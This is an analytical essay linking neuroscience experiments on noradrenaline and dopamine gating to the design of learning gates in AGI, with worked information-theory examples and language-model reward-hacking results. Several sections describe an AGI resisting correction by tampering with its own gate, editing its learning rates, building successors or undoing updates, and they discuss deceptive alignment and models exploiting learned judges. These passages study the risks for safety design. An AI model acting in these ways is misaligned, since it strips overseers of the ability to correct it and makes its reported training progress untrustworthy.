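The locus coeruleus, a small brainstem nucleus, is the cortex's main source of noradrenaline. In *The locus coeruleus broadcasts prediction errors across the cortex*, Jordan and Keller recorded the activity of its fibres in the cortex while mice ran through a virtual tunnel. The walls normally moved at a speed that matched the mouse's running. When the walls stopped for a second while the mouse kept running, the fibres became more active, and the response was stronger the faster the mouse was running. The fibres responded less to the same halt when the walls had been moving independently of the mouse. They also responded when the walls started to move while the mouse was standing still.

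The signal therefore reflected the size of the mismatch between what the mouse saw and what its movements led it to expect, regardless of which was larger. Because the signal has no sign, it is closer to a gate than to a teaching signal. It was also similar in visual and motor areas, as expected of a broadcast. The researchers think the locus coeruleus probably receives these errors from areas such as the cortex, but they did not test this.

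The researchers tested how activating the fibres affects plasticity. They used light to activate the fibres for about one second in every seven, over several minutes, while mice ran and the walls of the virtual tunnel moved normally. Afterwards, neurons in the visual cortex responded less to the movement of the walls during running. Responses fell only for the direction of movement a mouse sees when it runs forward. The change did not occur in control mice, or when the researchers activated the fibres while replaying the same scenes independently of the mouse's running. Mice in earlier work had shown a similar change after being raised for days with no visual experience outside the tunnel.

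Activating the fibres had little immediate effect on how the visual neurons fired, so the lasting change was not just a by-product of greater activity. This makes it the clearest case here of a neuromodulator system controlling plasticity rather than firing. Jordan and Keller acknowledge that their stimulation was probably much stronger than the activity a mismatch causes naturally. They also did not silence the fibres to see whether learning would stop. Because the locus coeruleus can release dopamine as well as noradrenaline, they don't claim to know which chemical was responsible.

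Plat, Chevallier and colleagues (2026), in *Orbitofrontal noradrenaline supports adaptive learning-rate adjustment in probabilistic reversal learning*, studied the learning rate in rats' behaviour. The rats chose between two levers, one more likely to give a reward than the other, and the researchers occasionally reversed the probabilities. A rat can't tell from a single unrewarded press whether the levers have switched or it was unlucky.

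In a simple model of this task, the rat changes V, the reward it expects from a lever, by k(r − V) after each press, where r is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and k is the learning rate. Suppose a lever has been paying 80% of the time and then fails three times in a row. With k = 0.1, V falls from 0.80 to 0.58, and with k = 0.4 it falls to 0.17. The higher rate is better if the levers have switched and worse if they haven't. A gate that raised k only after a real switch would be very informative, but it would need an estimate, based on the history of earlier trials, of how likely a switch was.

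A model that estimates change fitted the rats' choices better than models with a fixed learning rate. According to *IGF's How the brain tunes its learning rate under uncertainty*, an account from the institute of one of the researchers, noradrenaline release in the orbitofrontal cortex tracked the model's estimate of change on each trial. It fell during stable periods and rose just after a reversal. When the researchers inhibited the pathway from the locus coeruleus to this area, the rats kept pressing the old lever for longer after a reversal, but they did as well as before in stable periods and when rewards were certain. The model had predicted this pattern for an animal whose estimate of change no longer affected its learning rate.

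A related 2026 study by several of the same researchers (INCIA's Alessandro Piccin et al., *Cell Reports*) concludes that noradrenaline there acts as a "temporally precise early gate". The term fits the behaviour, but Plat and colleagues inferred the learning rate from the rats' choices and did not measure changes in connections, so part of the effect could come from rats that had noticed the reversal but were slow to abandon the old lever. According to CNRS, the French national research organisation, the mechanism has not been demonstrated in humans.

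The two noradrenaline studies cover most of the steps a learned gate requires. One found lasting changes in cortical neurons after artificial stimulation. The other found that the natural signal follows an estimate built up over many trials, and that learning is impaired without that signal. Neither traced a particular cortical representation through the locus coeruleus to a particular change in connections.

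### An artificial network that sets its own plasticity

Researchers can build this whole chain in an artificial network. An early example is *Backpropamine* (Miconi et al., 2019). Each connection has a total strength of w + αH, where w is the baseline and αH is the plastic part. H is a record of recent learning that starts at zero in each episode, and α determines how much that record counts.

At each moment the network computes its activity from its inputs and current connection strengths. One of its outputs is a modulator, M. Each connection then adds to H the product of M and the activity on its two sides. In a second version, M multiplies an eligibility trace instead, as in the three-factor rule. The new H changes the network's activity at the next moment, and therefore the next M.

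Only H changes within an episode. Gradient descent adjusts w, α and the weights that produce M over many episodes to improve the network's performance. On a maze task in which the reward's location changed between episodes, networks with this modulator did better than networks with equally plastic connections but no modulator. M can be positive or negative, so it acts as both a teaching signal and a gate.

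The design avoids the problem of finding u because training shapes the representations and the readout together. But training also optimises the modulator for the task score, so if the score has a flaw that the network can exploit, training will favour a modulator that helps the network learn to exploit it. A gate meant to protect an AGI's desires from a flawed reward function therefore can't be trained on that same reward and needs some other source of correction.

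### What the cortex uses its influence for

The animal experiments show that the cortex influences neuromodulator signals, but not that it does so to serve its own ends. In most of them, researchers altered the cortex from outside with a drug, a lesion or an electrode. Rats that could stop the shocks benefited when their prefrontal cortex restrained their serotonin neurons, but their signal was accurate. Rats that had been able to stop shocks a week earlier were also protected during shocks they could not stop, without an experimenter activating their cortex. Their signal was no longer accurate, but what the cortex had learned in the first session is enough to explain this, without supposing that the rats were trying to influence their own serotonin.

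To show that an animal uses its cortex to control its own learning, an experiment would have to give the animal a reason to prefer one state of the gate, then find that the animal can produce that state while its surroundings stay the same. Finding a pathway from the cortex to the gate is not enough, because the same connections could carry either an accurate estimate of the situation or a signal that suits the animal's current goals.

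## How the learner comes to influence the gate

*Reinforcement learning links spontaneous cortical dopamine impulses to reward* (Foo, Lozada and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar experiment in mice. The researchers implanted cells that change colour in the presence of dopamine into the part of the cortex that handles touch, and watched them through a thinned patch of skull. Even without any reward or cue, dopamine rose briefly about once every 140 seconds. Then, for nine mice, a computer checked the dopamine reading every quarter of a second and released a drop of sugar water whenever the reading passed a threshold. The threshold went up after each reward and otherwise drifted down. The mice got no light or sound cues about how they were doing.

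In the first hour-long session, the background level of dopamine stayed about the same, and the brief rises became neither larger nor more frequent. In the second session, the background level climbed to roughly 18 nanomolar above that of untrained mice. The brief rises became larger and more frequent, and lasted 43 seconds on average instead of 12. They also came earlier, perhaps from the first session on. Before training, dopamine rose about 11 seconds after a mouse began to lick, but after training it rose about 5 seconds before the licking began. The increase disappeared when the researchers withheld the sugar, and returned in the three mice for which they restored it.

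Sugar triggers dopamine release, so reward and dopamine might simply have driven each other up. Three other mice that got sugar at random times showed no such increase, which is evidence against this explanation, though three is a small control group. The experiment also doesn't show what the mice did to raise their dopamine, or whether this affected their learning. In Medical Xpress (2021), one of the researchers speculates that mice might influence these bursts to keep them from disrupting learning, but says this remains to be seen.

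The mice changed one of their own neuromodulators because doing so earned them a reward. A learner could similarly come to influence a learning gate by trial and error. It could also do so by directing its thoughts, by making self-confirming predictions, or through lasting changes in the gate itself.

### Selection by results

Most artificial networks learn by gradient descent. The training software calculates how a small change in each connection would alter the score, then adjusts the connections to improve it. If the score depends on the gate's output g, and g depends on the representation z, part of this calculation runs backwards through the gate. Training then changes z so that the gate's output improves the score. An engineer can prevent this with a line of code that makes the software treat g as a constant.

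That line doesn't stop trial-and-error learning, which never needed a gradient through the gate. A standard rule in reinforcement learning changes each connection in proportion to

(r − b) × ∂ log p(z)/∂w

Here r is the reward, b is the expected reward, and the last term is the direction in which to change the connection w to make the pattern z more likely. The formula has no term for how z led to the reward, so the rule strengthens z even if z did so by influencing the gate.

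Foo and colleagues' apparatus illustrates this, since no gradient could pass from the sugar dispenser back through the microscope into a mouse's brain. In *Real-time closed-loop feedback system for mouse mesoscale cortical signal and movement control*, mice likewise learned to produce the cortical signals that a computer rewarded, and by the tenth session they succeeded more than 70% of the time. When the researchers changed the rule for earning rewards on day 11, performance fell sharply before the mice learned the new rule.

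A learning gate doesn't hand out sugar. It does determine which results the learner learns from, though, and this alone can favour patterns that move it. Suppose an action brings a reward of 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so that its true value is 0.5. After each attempt, the AGI changes its estimate V by ηg(r − V). Suppose also that after a failure the AGI tends to think about the situation in a way that brings the gate down to 0.2, while after a success the gate stays at 1. V settles where the upward and downward changes balance:

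0.5 × 1 × (1 − V) = 0.5 × 0.2 × V

This gives V ≈ 0.83, so the AGI comes to want the action as if it succeeded five times in six, and will choose it over better actions. As a result, ways of thinking that shut the gate after failures become attached to the actions the AGI chooses most often.

This can happen without anyone intending it or the AGI knowing that it has a gate. The bias can either open or close the gate, since a pattern that opened it wider after successes would have the same effect as one that shut it after failures.

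Byrnes's separation of beliefs from desires would weaken this route. If reward doesn't train the world-model, it cannot directly teach the AGI to believe that a supervisor is absent. But reward can still train the AGI's choice of what to think about.

### Attention and imagination

The example gate with weights of 3, 3 and −4 opens to 0.88 when an AGI believes that an informed supervisor is watching, and to 0.02 when it believes nobody is. If the AGI is alone but imagines such a supervisor, and this activates the two relevant units at half strength, the weighted total rises from −4 to −1 and the gate opens to 0.27. With a real supervisor present, the AGI could lower the gate from 0.88 to 0.27 by concentrating on something else until those units were only half active. How far this works in a real network depends on how much imagining something has in common with believing it.

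Byrnes thinks that people constantly use their attention in this way to get reward. In *Reward Function Design*, he argues that merely imagining a friend being impressed gives a person a faint version of the pleasure of actually impressing them. The reward is weak but immediate, and he would not be surprised if some people turned their attention to it 10,000 times a day, often without noticing, though the number is a guess. If he is right about the mechanism, a habit of attention can develop around an internal signal without anyone planning it.

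People can also try to influence the gate on purpose. In *Cognitive Neurostimulation*, MacInnes, Dickerson and colleagues (2016) asked volunteers in a brain scanner to motivate themselves in order to activate their ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region with many dopamine neurons. Without training, the volunteers could not do so consistently. One group then practised with a picture of a thermometer that showed the region's activity. *Temporal structure of learning to regulate ventral tegmental area* (Hakimi, MacInnes and colleagues, 2018) describes the training of 19 people in this group. Each made fifteen 20-second attempts, with the thermometer updating every second. The researchers compared the region's activity during these attempts with its activity during a dull task, counting backwards from 300 in fours.

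After training, these people could raise the activity without the thermometer, while three comparison groups could not. Some people in the comparison groups had practised with random or false readings, so practice and encouragement alone don't explain the difference. The trend in a person's readings over the whole training session accounted for about a third of the variation in improvement between people.

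Participants could not move the signal just by wanting to. In Scientific American's *Training the Brain's Motivation Center*, one participant describes thinking about winning a million dollars, which had little effect, and then picturing running past a cheering crowd, which raised the thermometer reading. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, some participants believed they had succeeded when they had not. People seem to have a poor sense of what this part of their brain is doing, and the training worked by improving that sense.

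Results from other experiments differ on how much training people need. In *Neurofeedback-mediated self-regulation of the dopaminergic midbrain*, 32 people could raise midbrain activity by imagining rewarding scenes before they had any feedback. The 15 who then saw accurate feedback improved, while the other 17 saw a display that moved in the wrong direction. In *Analysis of individual differences in neurofeedback training illuminates successful self-regulation* (Hellrung, Kirschner and colleagues, 2022), only some of the 59 people trained learned to control the signal, and activity in brain areas associated with deliberate control increased only in those people.

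People can learn to lower the signal as well as raise it. In *Real-Time fMRI Neurofeedback Modulation of Dopaminergic Midbrain Activity in Young Adults* (Gu, Chan and colleagues, 2025), twenty people at risk of compulsive gaming tried to lower the signal after seeing images from games. The ten who saw readings from their own ventral tegmental area gained more control over the signal than the ten who saw readings from an unrelated area.

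All of these studies used scanners that measure blood oxygen, which is only an indirect sign of dopamine release. They show that people can raise or lower activity in a neuromodulator region by thinking, at least for 20 seconds at a time, but not whether this control affects what they learn or lets them switch learning on or off. Alison Adcock, who led the 2016 work, told Duke Today (2016) that her team had not yet tested whether the training changed behaviour.

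### Predictions that confirm themselves

A short-term predictor learns from the difference s − p, where s is the supervisor signal and p is its own prediction. When a golf ball hits someone in the face, innate circuits set s, and the predictor corrects itself. But often the senses provide no decisive evidence. In Byrnes's account, the Steering Subsystem can then adopt the prediction as its own output, which makes s equal to p, so the predictor learns nothing.

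Byrnes calls this defer-to-predictor mode. It lets a person react to things that no innate detector can pick up, such as a spider that has crawled under the bed. However, it also means that the prediction produces the reaction it predicts. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he uses this to explain why people stay afraid of harmless spiders. If just thinking of a spider is enough to set off strong arousal, nothing in the brain indicates that this arousal is unwarranted for a garden spider. Thousands of encounters may leave the fear unchanged, and correcting it may take carefully designed exposure therapy.

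The writer Scott Alexander discussed the same phenomenon in a 2021 essay on trapped priors. A prior is what someone expects before seeing new evidence, and it is trapped when new evidence no longer changes it. Byrnes objects to some of Alexander's framing but agrees that a self-fulfilling prediction can in effect pause learning. Lasting phobias are consistent with this account but don't prove it, because people with phobias also avoid what they fear and so have few chances to unlearn the fear.

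The same problem could arise, without the learner wanting it, if the gate's state were partly a learned prediction. Suppose a predictor learns to anticipate an innate "person present" signal, and the gate follows the prediction whenever the innate detectors are silent. If the predictor has wrongly learned that email never comes from people, the gate stays shut while the learner reads email. No face or voice arrives to correct the error, so it persists. If the predictor had instead learned to treat a chatbot as a person, the gate would keep opening for the chatbot.

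The trap becomes lopsided if the gate also controls how fast its own weights change. A correction that the gate can make fairly quickly at an output of 0.88 takes more than forty times as long at 0.02. A wrongly open gate can therefore learn to shut, but a wrongly shut one may stay shut even when accurate evidence is available. An engineer could avoid this by training the gate's weights at a rate that the gate doesn't control.

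### Changes in the gate's own neurons

Experience can also change the neurons that release a neuromodulator. For a doctoral thesis, *Contextualizing experience*, Martins (2014) recorded from noradrenaline neurons in the locus coeruleus of anaesthetised rats. At first these neurons did not respond to pure tones. After one to five minutes of a tone paired with foot shocks, the tone alone made them fire, and it continued to do so for an hour or more.

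Martins then replaced the shocks with direct electrical stimulation of the neurons. In recordings from 27 neurons in nine rats, firing in response to the tone was still 2.7 standard deviations above the earlier baseline four to ten hours after a single pairing. The new response did not develop when Martins applied a drug to the locus coeruleus that blocks NMDA receptors, which many lasting changes in connections between neurons require. This suggests that the change took place in that nucleus and was not just passed on from elsewhere.

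The same pairing changed the auditory cortex. Neurons that had responded best to another pitch began responding best to the paired one, and the change lasted at least 11 hours. When Martins blocked plasticity in the locus coeruleus, the change lasted only about four hours. Applying noradrenaline directly to the cortex along with a tone produced a change that lasted less than an hour.

The timing of the noradrenaline suggests why. Blocking the cortex's noradrenaline receptors during the pairing only delayed the change, but blocking them from about half an hour afterwards reversed it. Martins concludes that each later tone activates the altered locus coeruleus, which releases more noradrenaline and so maintains the change in the cortex. If this is right, one brief event can change when the signal comes on, and the signal can then preserve what the brain learned from the event.

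The effects extended to behaviour. Martins trained rats to respond to a tone for food and measured how well they detected quiet versions of it, using a score that is zero at chance level. Twelve hours after a single pairing of about three minutes, the average score of 16 rats had risen from 0.57 to 1.25. In six rats that first received the NMDA blocker in the locus coeruleus, the score did not improve. Six of the paired rats still scored 1.04 after 20 days. For an hour or two after the pairing, however, the rats were worse at telling the tone from others close to it in pitch. *Coordinated forms of noradrenergic plasticity in the locus coeruleus* (Martins and Froemke, 2015) reports the main findings.

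The gate's response can also weaken with experience. In *Phasic locus coeruleus activity enhances trace fear conditioning by increasing dopamine release*, mice heard the same tone over three days, and their locus coeruleus came to respond less to it. The change could be in the locus coeruleus itself or in the areas that send it input.

The researchers controlled both the tone and the stimulation, so the rats did not choose to change their locus coeruleus. But a learner partly controls what it perceives or thinks about when something arousing happens, so it could affect which patterns later open the gate. The nearest equivalent in an artificial system is a gate whose weights u keep training while the AGI operates. Engineers can freeze u, but the representation the gate reads may keep changing.

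### Why an AGI might want its desires to stay the same

An AGI that understood its gate could use any of these routes deliberately to protect its current desires. It would want to protect them by default, because a planner judges every possible future by the desires it has now. Suppose an AGI is working on a project that has an 80% chance of success if it keeps wanting the project, and a 10% chance if an update removes that desire. Because the AGI currently wants the project to succeed, it will count the 70-point drop against the update. Any easy way of preventing the update will look like a good plan, even if the AGI places no value on its desires for their own sake.

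To carry out such a plan through a learned gate, the AGI would have to foresee the update and know which thoughts shut the gate. It might then habitually think those thoughts whenever its work was about to receive a bad mark. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* lists more direct methods the AGI could use to bypass the gate, such as changing its own learning rates, building a successor that updates differently, or adding a button that lets it inspect each update and undo it. People have no real equivalent, because brain surgery is much harder than editing code.

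Some alignment researchers consider this behaviour useful. Byrnes cites a 2022 proposal by Alex Turner in which an AI with good early desires becomes reflective enough to manage its own "value drift". Others worry about the same ability in an AI with bad early desires. Such an AI could anticipate how training will change it and behave well only to avoid correction, which the literature calls deceptive alignment.

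Byrnes considers this argument "real and important" but not conclusive, because an AGI may also have desires that lead it to accept or even seek change. He points to people as proof that this is possible. A young radical may ask to be shot by friends if he ever turns conservative, yet decades later turn conservative and feel older and wiser.

Byrnes also mentions a cynical reading, on which people approve of these changes because they had no choice and are judging the result by the desires they ended up with. This weakens the example considerably, because the relevant case is a person who could prevent a change and lets it happen, and few people can choose whether growing older changes their desires. People who do have some control sometimes use it to defend the desires they endorse. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, which Byrnes describes in *Reward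 Function Design* as essentially editing one's own reward function to agree with one's value function. But people also go to university, have children and enter therapy knowing that their desires will change. The human evidence supports his position that the motive is a strong default with exceptions, but it doesn't show how an engineer could make an AGI an exception.

### People live with the same exposure

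Human brains seem open to all of these influences. The cortex sends signals to neuromodulator nuclei, people choose what to think about, and experience changes the nuclei themselves. Most people still learn from their mistakes, so a learned gate may seem safe enough.

The experiments give this objection some support. Untrained people had trouble activating their own dopamine regions, and some could not do it even after training. The mice in Foo and colleagues' study raised their dopamine only while they received sugar for doing so. In ordinary life, the link between a thought, a neuromodulator and a later benefit is probably too weak or too slow for anyone to learn much control. A person who never learned from failure would also soon run into trouble, and that feedback limits the damage.

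But this protection comes largely from ignorance and poor access, and both can change. When researchers give animals an easy way to activate their dopamine neurons, the animals use it. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) found that mice readily learned to press a lever that stimulated these neurons with a laser. Unlike mice that press for food, they did not slow down as they got their fill. In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015) found that every mouse took up self-stimulation of the ventral tegmental area, and used this as a model of addiction. These results probably overstate how attractive a gate would be, because the stimulation acts as a reward and a pure gate would offer none. They still suggest that a brain's ordinary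 good behaviour depends on not having such easy access to its dopamine neurons.

An AGI might have more direct control over its gate. It could read research on its own design, run experiments on copies of itself, and perhaps inspect the activity that its gate takes as input. That would give it much better information than the volunteers in the scanner got from a thermometer on a screen.

The objection also relies on a standard of success that doesn't fit the safety problem. People count as functioning well when they pursue goals they themselves endorse. By that standard, preventing an update can be a success, as when someone avoids an addictive drug. A brain-like AGI could be competent, stable and content with its desires while its gate blocked every correction its programmers tried to make.

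## How much the trade-off costs: a worked example and evidence from language models

Whether a gate should read learned concepts or innate detectors depends on how much accuracy the concepts add and how much influence over the gate they give the learner. No brain-like AGI exists to measure, so any figures have to come from invented examples or other systems. Language models are the most useful of those systems because engineers have trained them with rewards from both fixed programs and learned judges, and have recorded how each type of reward fails.

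### Defining the two properties

Let Y be 1 at moments when learning should be on and 0 at other moments, and let G be 1 when the gate is open and 0 when it is shut. The gate's informativeness is the mutual information between the two:

I(G; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | G)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(Y | G) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who can see the gate's state. A gate that opens and shuts regardless of Y scores zero, and a perfect gate scores H(Y). A gate that is always wrong also scores H(Y), because an observer who knew it was always wrong could work out Y from it. An engineer therefore also needs to know the gate's error rate.

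A gate is vulnerable to tampering if the learner's desires, plans or attention can change it without changing the situation. To test for this, an engineer would hold the situation fixed, vary the learner's desires and plans, and record how far the gate moves. A gate controlled by a clock would not move, while the earlier gate with weights of 3, 3 and −4 would move from 0.88 to 0.27.

The strength of a tampering path depends on how easily and how often the learner can use it, as well as on how far it can move the gate. The same gate can therefore be tamper-resistant with a weak learner but not with a capable one. If we measured only the largest possible movement, a face detector would be worse than the learned gate, because a photograph in front of the camera opens the detector completely.

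A high informativeness score is no evidence that a gate is tamper-resistant. Mutual information measures how the gate behaved over some set of moments, but tamper-resistance depends on how it would behave if the learner wanted something else. A learned gate could work almost perfectly for a year because the learner had no reason to interfere with it.

### Why a simple gate benefits from learned concepts

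Learned concepts can make a gate more informative, even though they contain no more information about Y than the full record of what the AGI has seen and heard. The learner derives its concepts from that record, and a theorem called the data processing inequality guarantees that computing on data cannot increase the data's mutual information with anything else.

The explanation is that a simple gate cannot use most of that information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the information in X about Y that is usable by a limited observer:

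I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

V is the set of prediction methods available to the observer. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise any of these methods can achieve with access to X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest without X. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the method gave to the true answer. Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible method, but if V is smaller, computation can increase usable information. For example, an encrypted message contains the same information as the plain text, but an observer who cannot break the code can predict almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it.

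Suppose that one sensor detects which of two supervisors' faces is in view, and another detects which of their voices is audible. Learning should be on only when the face and voice match, and all four combinations are equally common. Together, the sensors determine whether learning should be on, so they contain one bit about Y. A gate that takes a weighted sum of the two sensors can use none of that information, because learning should be on exactly half the time for each face and each voice, so the gate can do no better than always output 0.5. If the learner has a unit that is active whenever the face and voice match, the same kind of gate can read that unit and use the whole bit.

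Usable information can also fall. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), a representation that encodes something in a highly nonlinear form may contain a lot of information about it but little that is usable. So an AGI could still know that a supervisor is present after its representation has changed into a form the gate cannot read.

Xu and colleagues prove that usable information, unlike ordinary mutual information, is practical to estimate from samples. The error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. An engineer who had labelled enough moments could therefore estimate how much a gate would gain from the learner's representation. But the guarantee covers only moments like those in the sample, so the estimate no longer applies if the learner begins to tamper after the engineer takes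 the measurements.

### A worked example

Suppose learning should be on in 20% of moments. The uncertainty about Y is then 0.72 bits, which is the most information any gate could give about Y. An innate gate opens in 70% of the moments when it should (its hits) and in 10% of the moments when it shouldn't (its false alarms). It is wrong in 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 14% of moments. A gate that never opened would be wrong in 20%, so the innate gate is only modestly better than no learning.

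The innate gate is open in 22% of moments. Learning should be on in 64% of these, which leaves 0.95 bits of uncertainty. When the gate is shut, learning should be on in 8% of moments, which leaves 0.39 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.51 bits, so the gate's informativeness is 0.72 − 0.51 = 0.21 bits.

A learned gate with a 95% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate is wrong in 2.6% of moments. The same calculation gives it about 0.56 bits of information.

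Now suppose that tampering makes the learned gate wrong in a share t of moments, chosen at random. Its error rate becomes

0.026 × (1 − t) + t

The learned gate makes fewer errors than the innate gate, which has a 14% error rate, as long as the tampering rate t is below about 11.7%. It provides more information, measured in bits, until t reaches about 15%.

However, a learner that wanted to protect its desires would tamper when an update threatened them, rather than at random. Suppose 1% of all moments are critical in this way, learning should be on in all of them, and the learner shuts the gate each time. The learned gate's error rate rises only from 2.6% to about 3.6%, and its informativeness falls from 0.56 to 0.51 bits. By either average, it still looks far better than the innate gate, even though it opens at none of the critical moments and the innate gate opens at 70% of them.

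The innate gate is the better choice if a missed update at a critical moment does more than about 16 times as much harm as an ordinary error. That threshold is low for an AGI, because a single blocked correction could leave a dangerous desire in place, while most ordinary errors make little difference. To compare two gates, an engineer would therefore need their error rates at the critical moments, which are rare and hard to identify in advance.

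### Relying less on data that people can manipulate

Economists have studied a similar choice. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider decision-makers such as a search engine that wants to rank websites by quality but sees only data that the sites' owners can manipulate. In their model the decision is d = βx + β₀, where x is the data and β is how strongly the decision depends on it. The owners respond to β, so that

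x = q + mβs

Here q is a site's true quality, s is its owner's skill at gaming the ranking, and m is how easy the data are to manipulate. The more the search engine relies on the data, the more the owners distort them. The search engine's objective is to minimise the average of (d − q)².

Take the case where q and s are uncorrelated, each has a variance of 1, and m = 1. With the best choice of β₀, the average loss is

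(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the loss from ignoring real differences in quality, and the second is the loss from acting on manipulation. A search engine that ignored the data (β = 0) would have a loss of 1. One that estimated β before anyone manipulated the data would give them full weight (β = 1), and its loss would also be 1. If it kept re-estimating β as the owners adjusted, β would settle at about 0.68, with a loss of 0.32. The lowest possible loss is 0.29, when β is about 0.59.

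Re-estimation does not lead to 0.59, because once owners have adjusted to that value, the data are good enough to justify a β of 0.74. The decision-maker has to commit in advance to relying on the data less than seems justified. This helps because 0.68 is already the best weight for the data available at that point, so lowering β slightly loses almost no accuracy but noticeably reduces manipulation.

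For a learning gate, β would be the weight on the learned representation, and s would be how strongly the learner is inclined to push the gate at a given moment. The result suggests that an engineer should set this weight below the value that scores best in tests of the gate's accuracy, and should not raise it when the gate does well in those tests. Regularly refitting the gate to recent data is the procedure that settles at 0.68. Frankel and Kartik also suggest that a decision-maker with several sources of data should reduce its reliance most on those easiest to manipulate. This is a reason to keep an innate detector beside a learned one, whether the gate requires a signal from both or from only one.

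The model assumes that the decision rule and the owners' response are both linear, that the decision-maker can commit to its rule, and that the decision-maker cares only about true quality. The advice can reverse if the decision-maker also values gaming skill, as a college might if skill at preparing for tests predicts later success. In the case above, the advice reverses when gaming skill makes up more than about 38% of what the decision-maker wants to match.

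The assumption most likely to fail for an AGI is the linear response, which in the model means that halving the weight β halves the distortion. An AGI that needed to shut the gate once, to save a desire it cared about, might push as hard as necessary whatever the weight. A lower weight would then help only if it made the AGI unable to shut the gate.

### When the trade-off disappears

If an innate detector is as accurate as a learned one, the engineer loses nothing by using it. This is nearly the case in the controlled building described earlier, where every face belongs to an informed supervisor.

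A learned gate is also safe if the learner cannot influence it, or influences it by the same amount at every moment. In Frankel and Kartik's model, manipulation is harmful only because some website owners are better at it than others. If they all inflated their data equally, the search engine could subtract the distortion. An engineer could likewise correct for a learner that always pushed its gate up by 0.1, but not for one that pushed only when it had something to protect.

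Manipulation can preserve information even when some people find it easier than others. The standard example is the economist Michael Spence's signalling model, in which people with higher true values find it easier to raise their data. Everyone's data go up but the order stays the same, so an observer can still infer the true values. A gate would have this property if the learner found it easiest to open the gate when learning should be on. But a learner protecting its desires wants the gate shut at those moments.

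Finally, the learner might want the gate to be accurate. An AGI that wanted people to correct its mistakes would have no reason to tamper with it. Engineers who could rely on that would need the gate much less, though they might still want one to guard against flaws in the reward or the accidental influences described earlier.

### Reward as a third factor

Engineers often train language models with policy-gradient rules, a family that includes the trial-and-error rule in the previous section:

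Δw = η × (r − b) × ∂ log p/∂w

This has the form of a three-factor rule, as a single unit can show. Suppose that the unit fires with probability p, which is the squashed sum of its weighted inputs, and let a be 1 if it fires and 0 if it doesn't. For a connection from a sending unit with activity v, the last term works out as

(a − p) × v

This is the sending unit's activity multiplied by the difference between the receiving unit's actual and expected output. It depends only on the two sides of the connection, so it corresponds to the trace e, and r − b to the modulator M. If v = 1, p = 0.3 and the unit fires, then e = 0.7. With η = 0.1 and a reward 0.5 above expectation, the connection gains 0.035. Frémaux and Gerstner give a version for spiking neurons, in which the trace measures how far joint firings exceed their expected number, and then decays.

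A language model produces an answer in many steps, and the same reward multiplies the terms for all of them, much as a neuromodulator reaches many connections at once. In one widely used method, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and M for each answer is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, M is 1.73 for the right answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones. If all 16 get the same reward, M is zero for every answer and, as with a shut gate, the model learns nothing from the question.

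Reward is a teaching signal rather than a pure gate, but engineers face the same design question of what M should depend on.

### Fixed checks and learned judges

Engineers can calculate the reward with a fixed check or a learned judge. A fixed check is a program that compares an answer with an answer key or runs code against tests. It resembles an innate detector because engineers write its rules before training starts. A learned judge is a trained model that assesses whether an answer is good, and it can recognise a right answer in a form that nobody anticipated.

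The Chinese company DeepSeek chose fixed checks over learned reward models for mathematics, programming and logic when it trained its first well-known reasoning model. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), says learned reward models are "susceptible to reward hacking" in large-scale training, where the model being trained raises its reward without getting better at the task. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

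DeepSeek still needed some learned reward models, because no simple program can check whether a reply is helpful or harmless. It trained one on 66,000 pairs of replies and another on 106,000 replies labelled safe or unsafe. The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference-based reward only in the final 400 because it had found that longer use might lead to reward hacking.

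Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of reward directly in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (earlier titled *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*). They first measured each checker's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall, the share of right answers that it accepts. On a strong model's answers to mathematics questions, three common fixed checkers had at least 99% precision and 78% to 95% recall, depending on the checker and the questions. On science questions, precision stayed at 98% or more, but recall was only 35% to 58%. Recall was also lower when stronger models wrote the answers.

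The researchers tested learned judges on the mathematics answers that one fixed checker had not accepted. On these hard cases, a small general-purpose model had an average precision of 68% and a recall of 49%. Fine-tuning it to judge answers raised these figures to 73% and 62%. One publicly available specialist judge reached 90% and 86%.

Huang and colleagues then trained a language model with different rewards. The runs with a judge used it to recheck whatever the fixed checker had rejected. The mathematics scores in this table are average percentages over six tests, and the science scores come from a single test.

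| Training questions | Before training | Fixed check alone | With the specialist judge | With the fine-tuned small judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, first set | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Mathematics, second set | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| Science | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The specialist judge added about two points in mathematics and 3.6 in science, where the fixed check had missed more right answers. The model learned to exploit the fine-tuned small judge in all three runs. In two of them it did worse than with the fixed check alone, and in science it ended slightly below where it had started. The mathematics figures come from the best point in each run, so they overstate how well training went. In the first mathematics run, accuracy collapsed after about 450 steps.

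The accuracy tests had not revealed this problem. Fine-tuning had improved the small judge's precision and recall, yet the run with the original version had no such problem and reached a score of 57.3 on the first set of questions, slightly higher than the run with the specialist judge.

However, one learned judge in the study, which gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, was much harder to exploit. Across six representative types of attack, it accepted misleading answers at most about 1% of the time, compared with 11% to 35% for the fine-tuned small judge. When the researchers used it in training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference judge's. This result comes from a single run, and the reference judge, GPT-4o, is itself a learned model, though its verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators.

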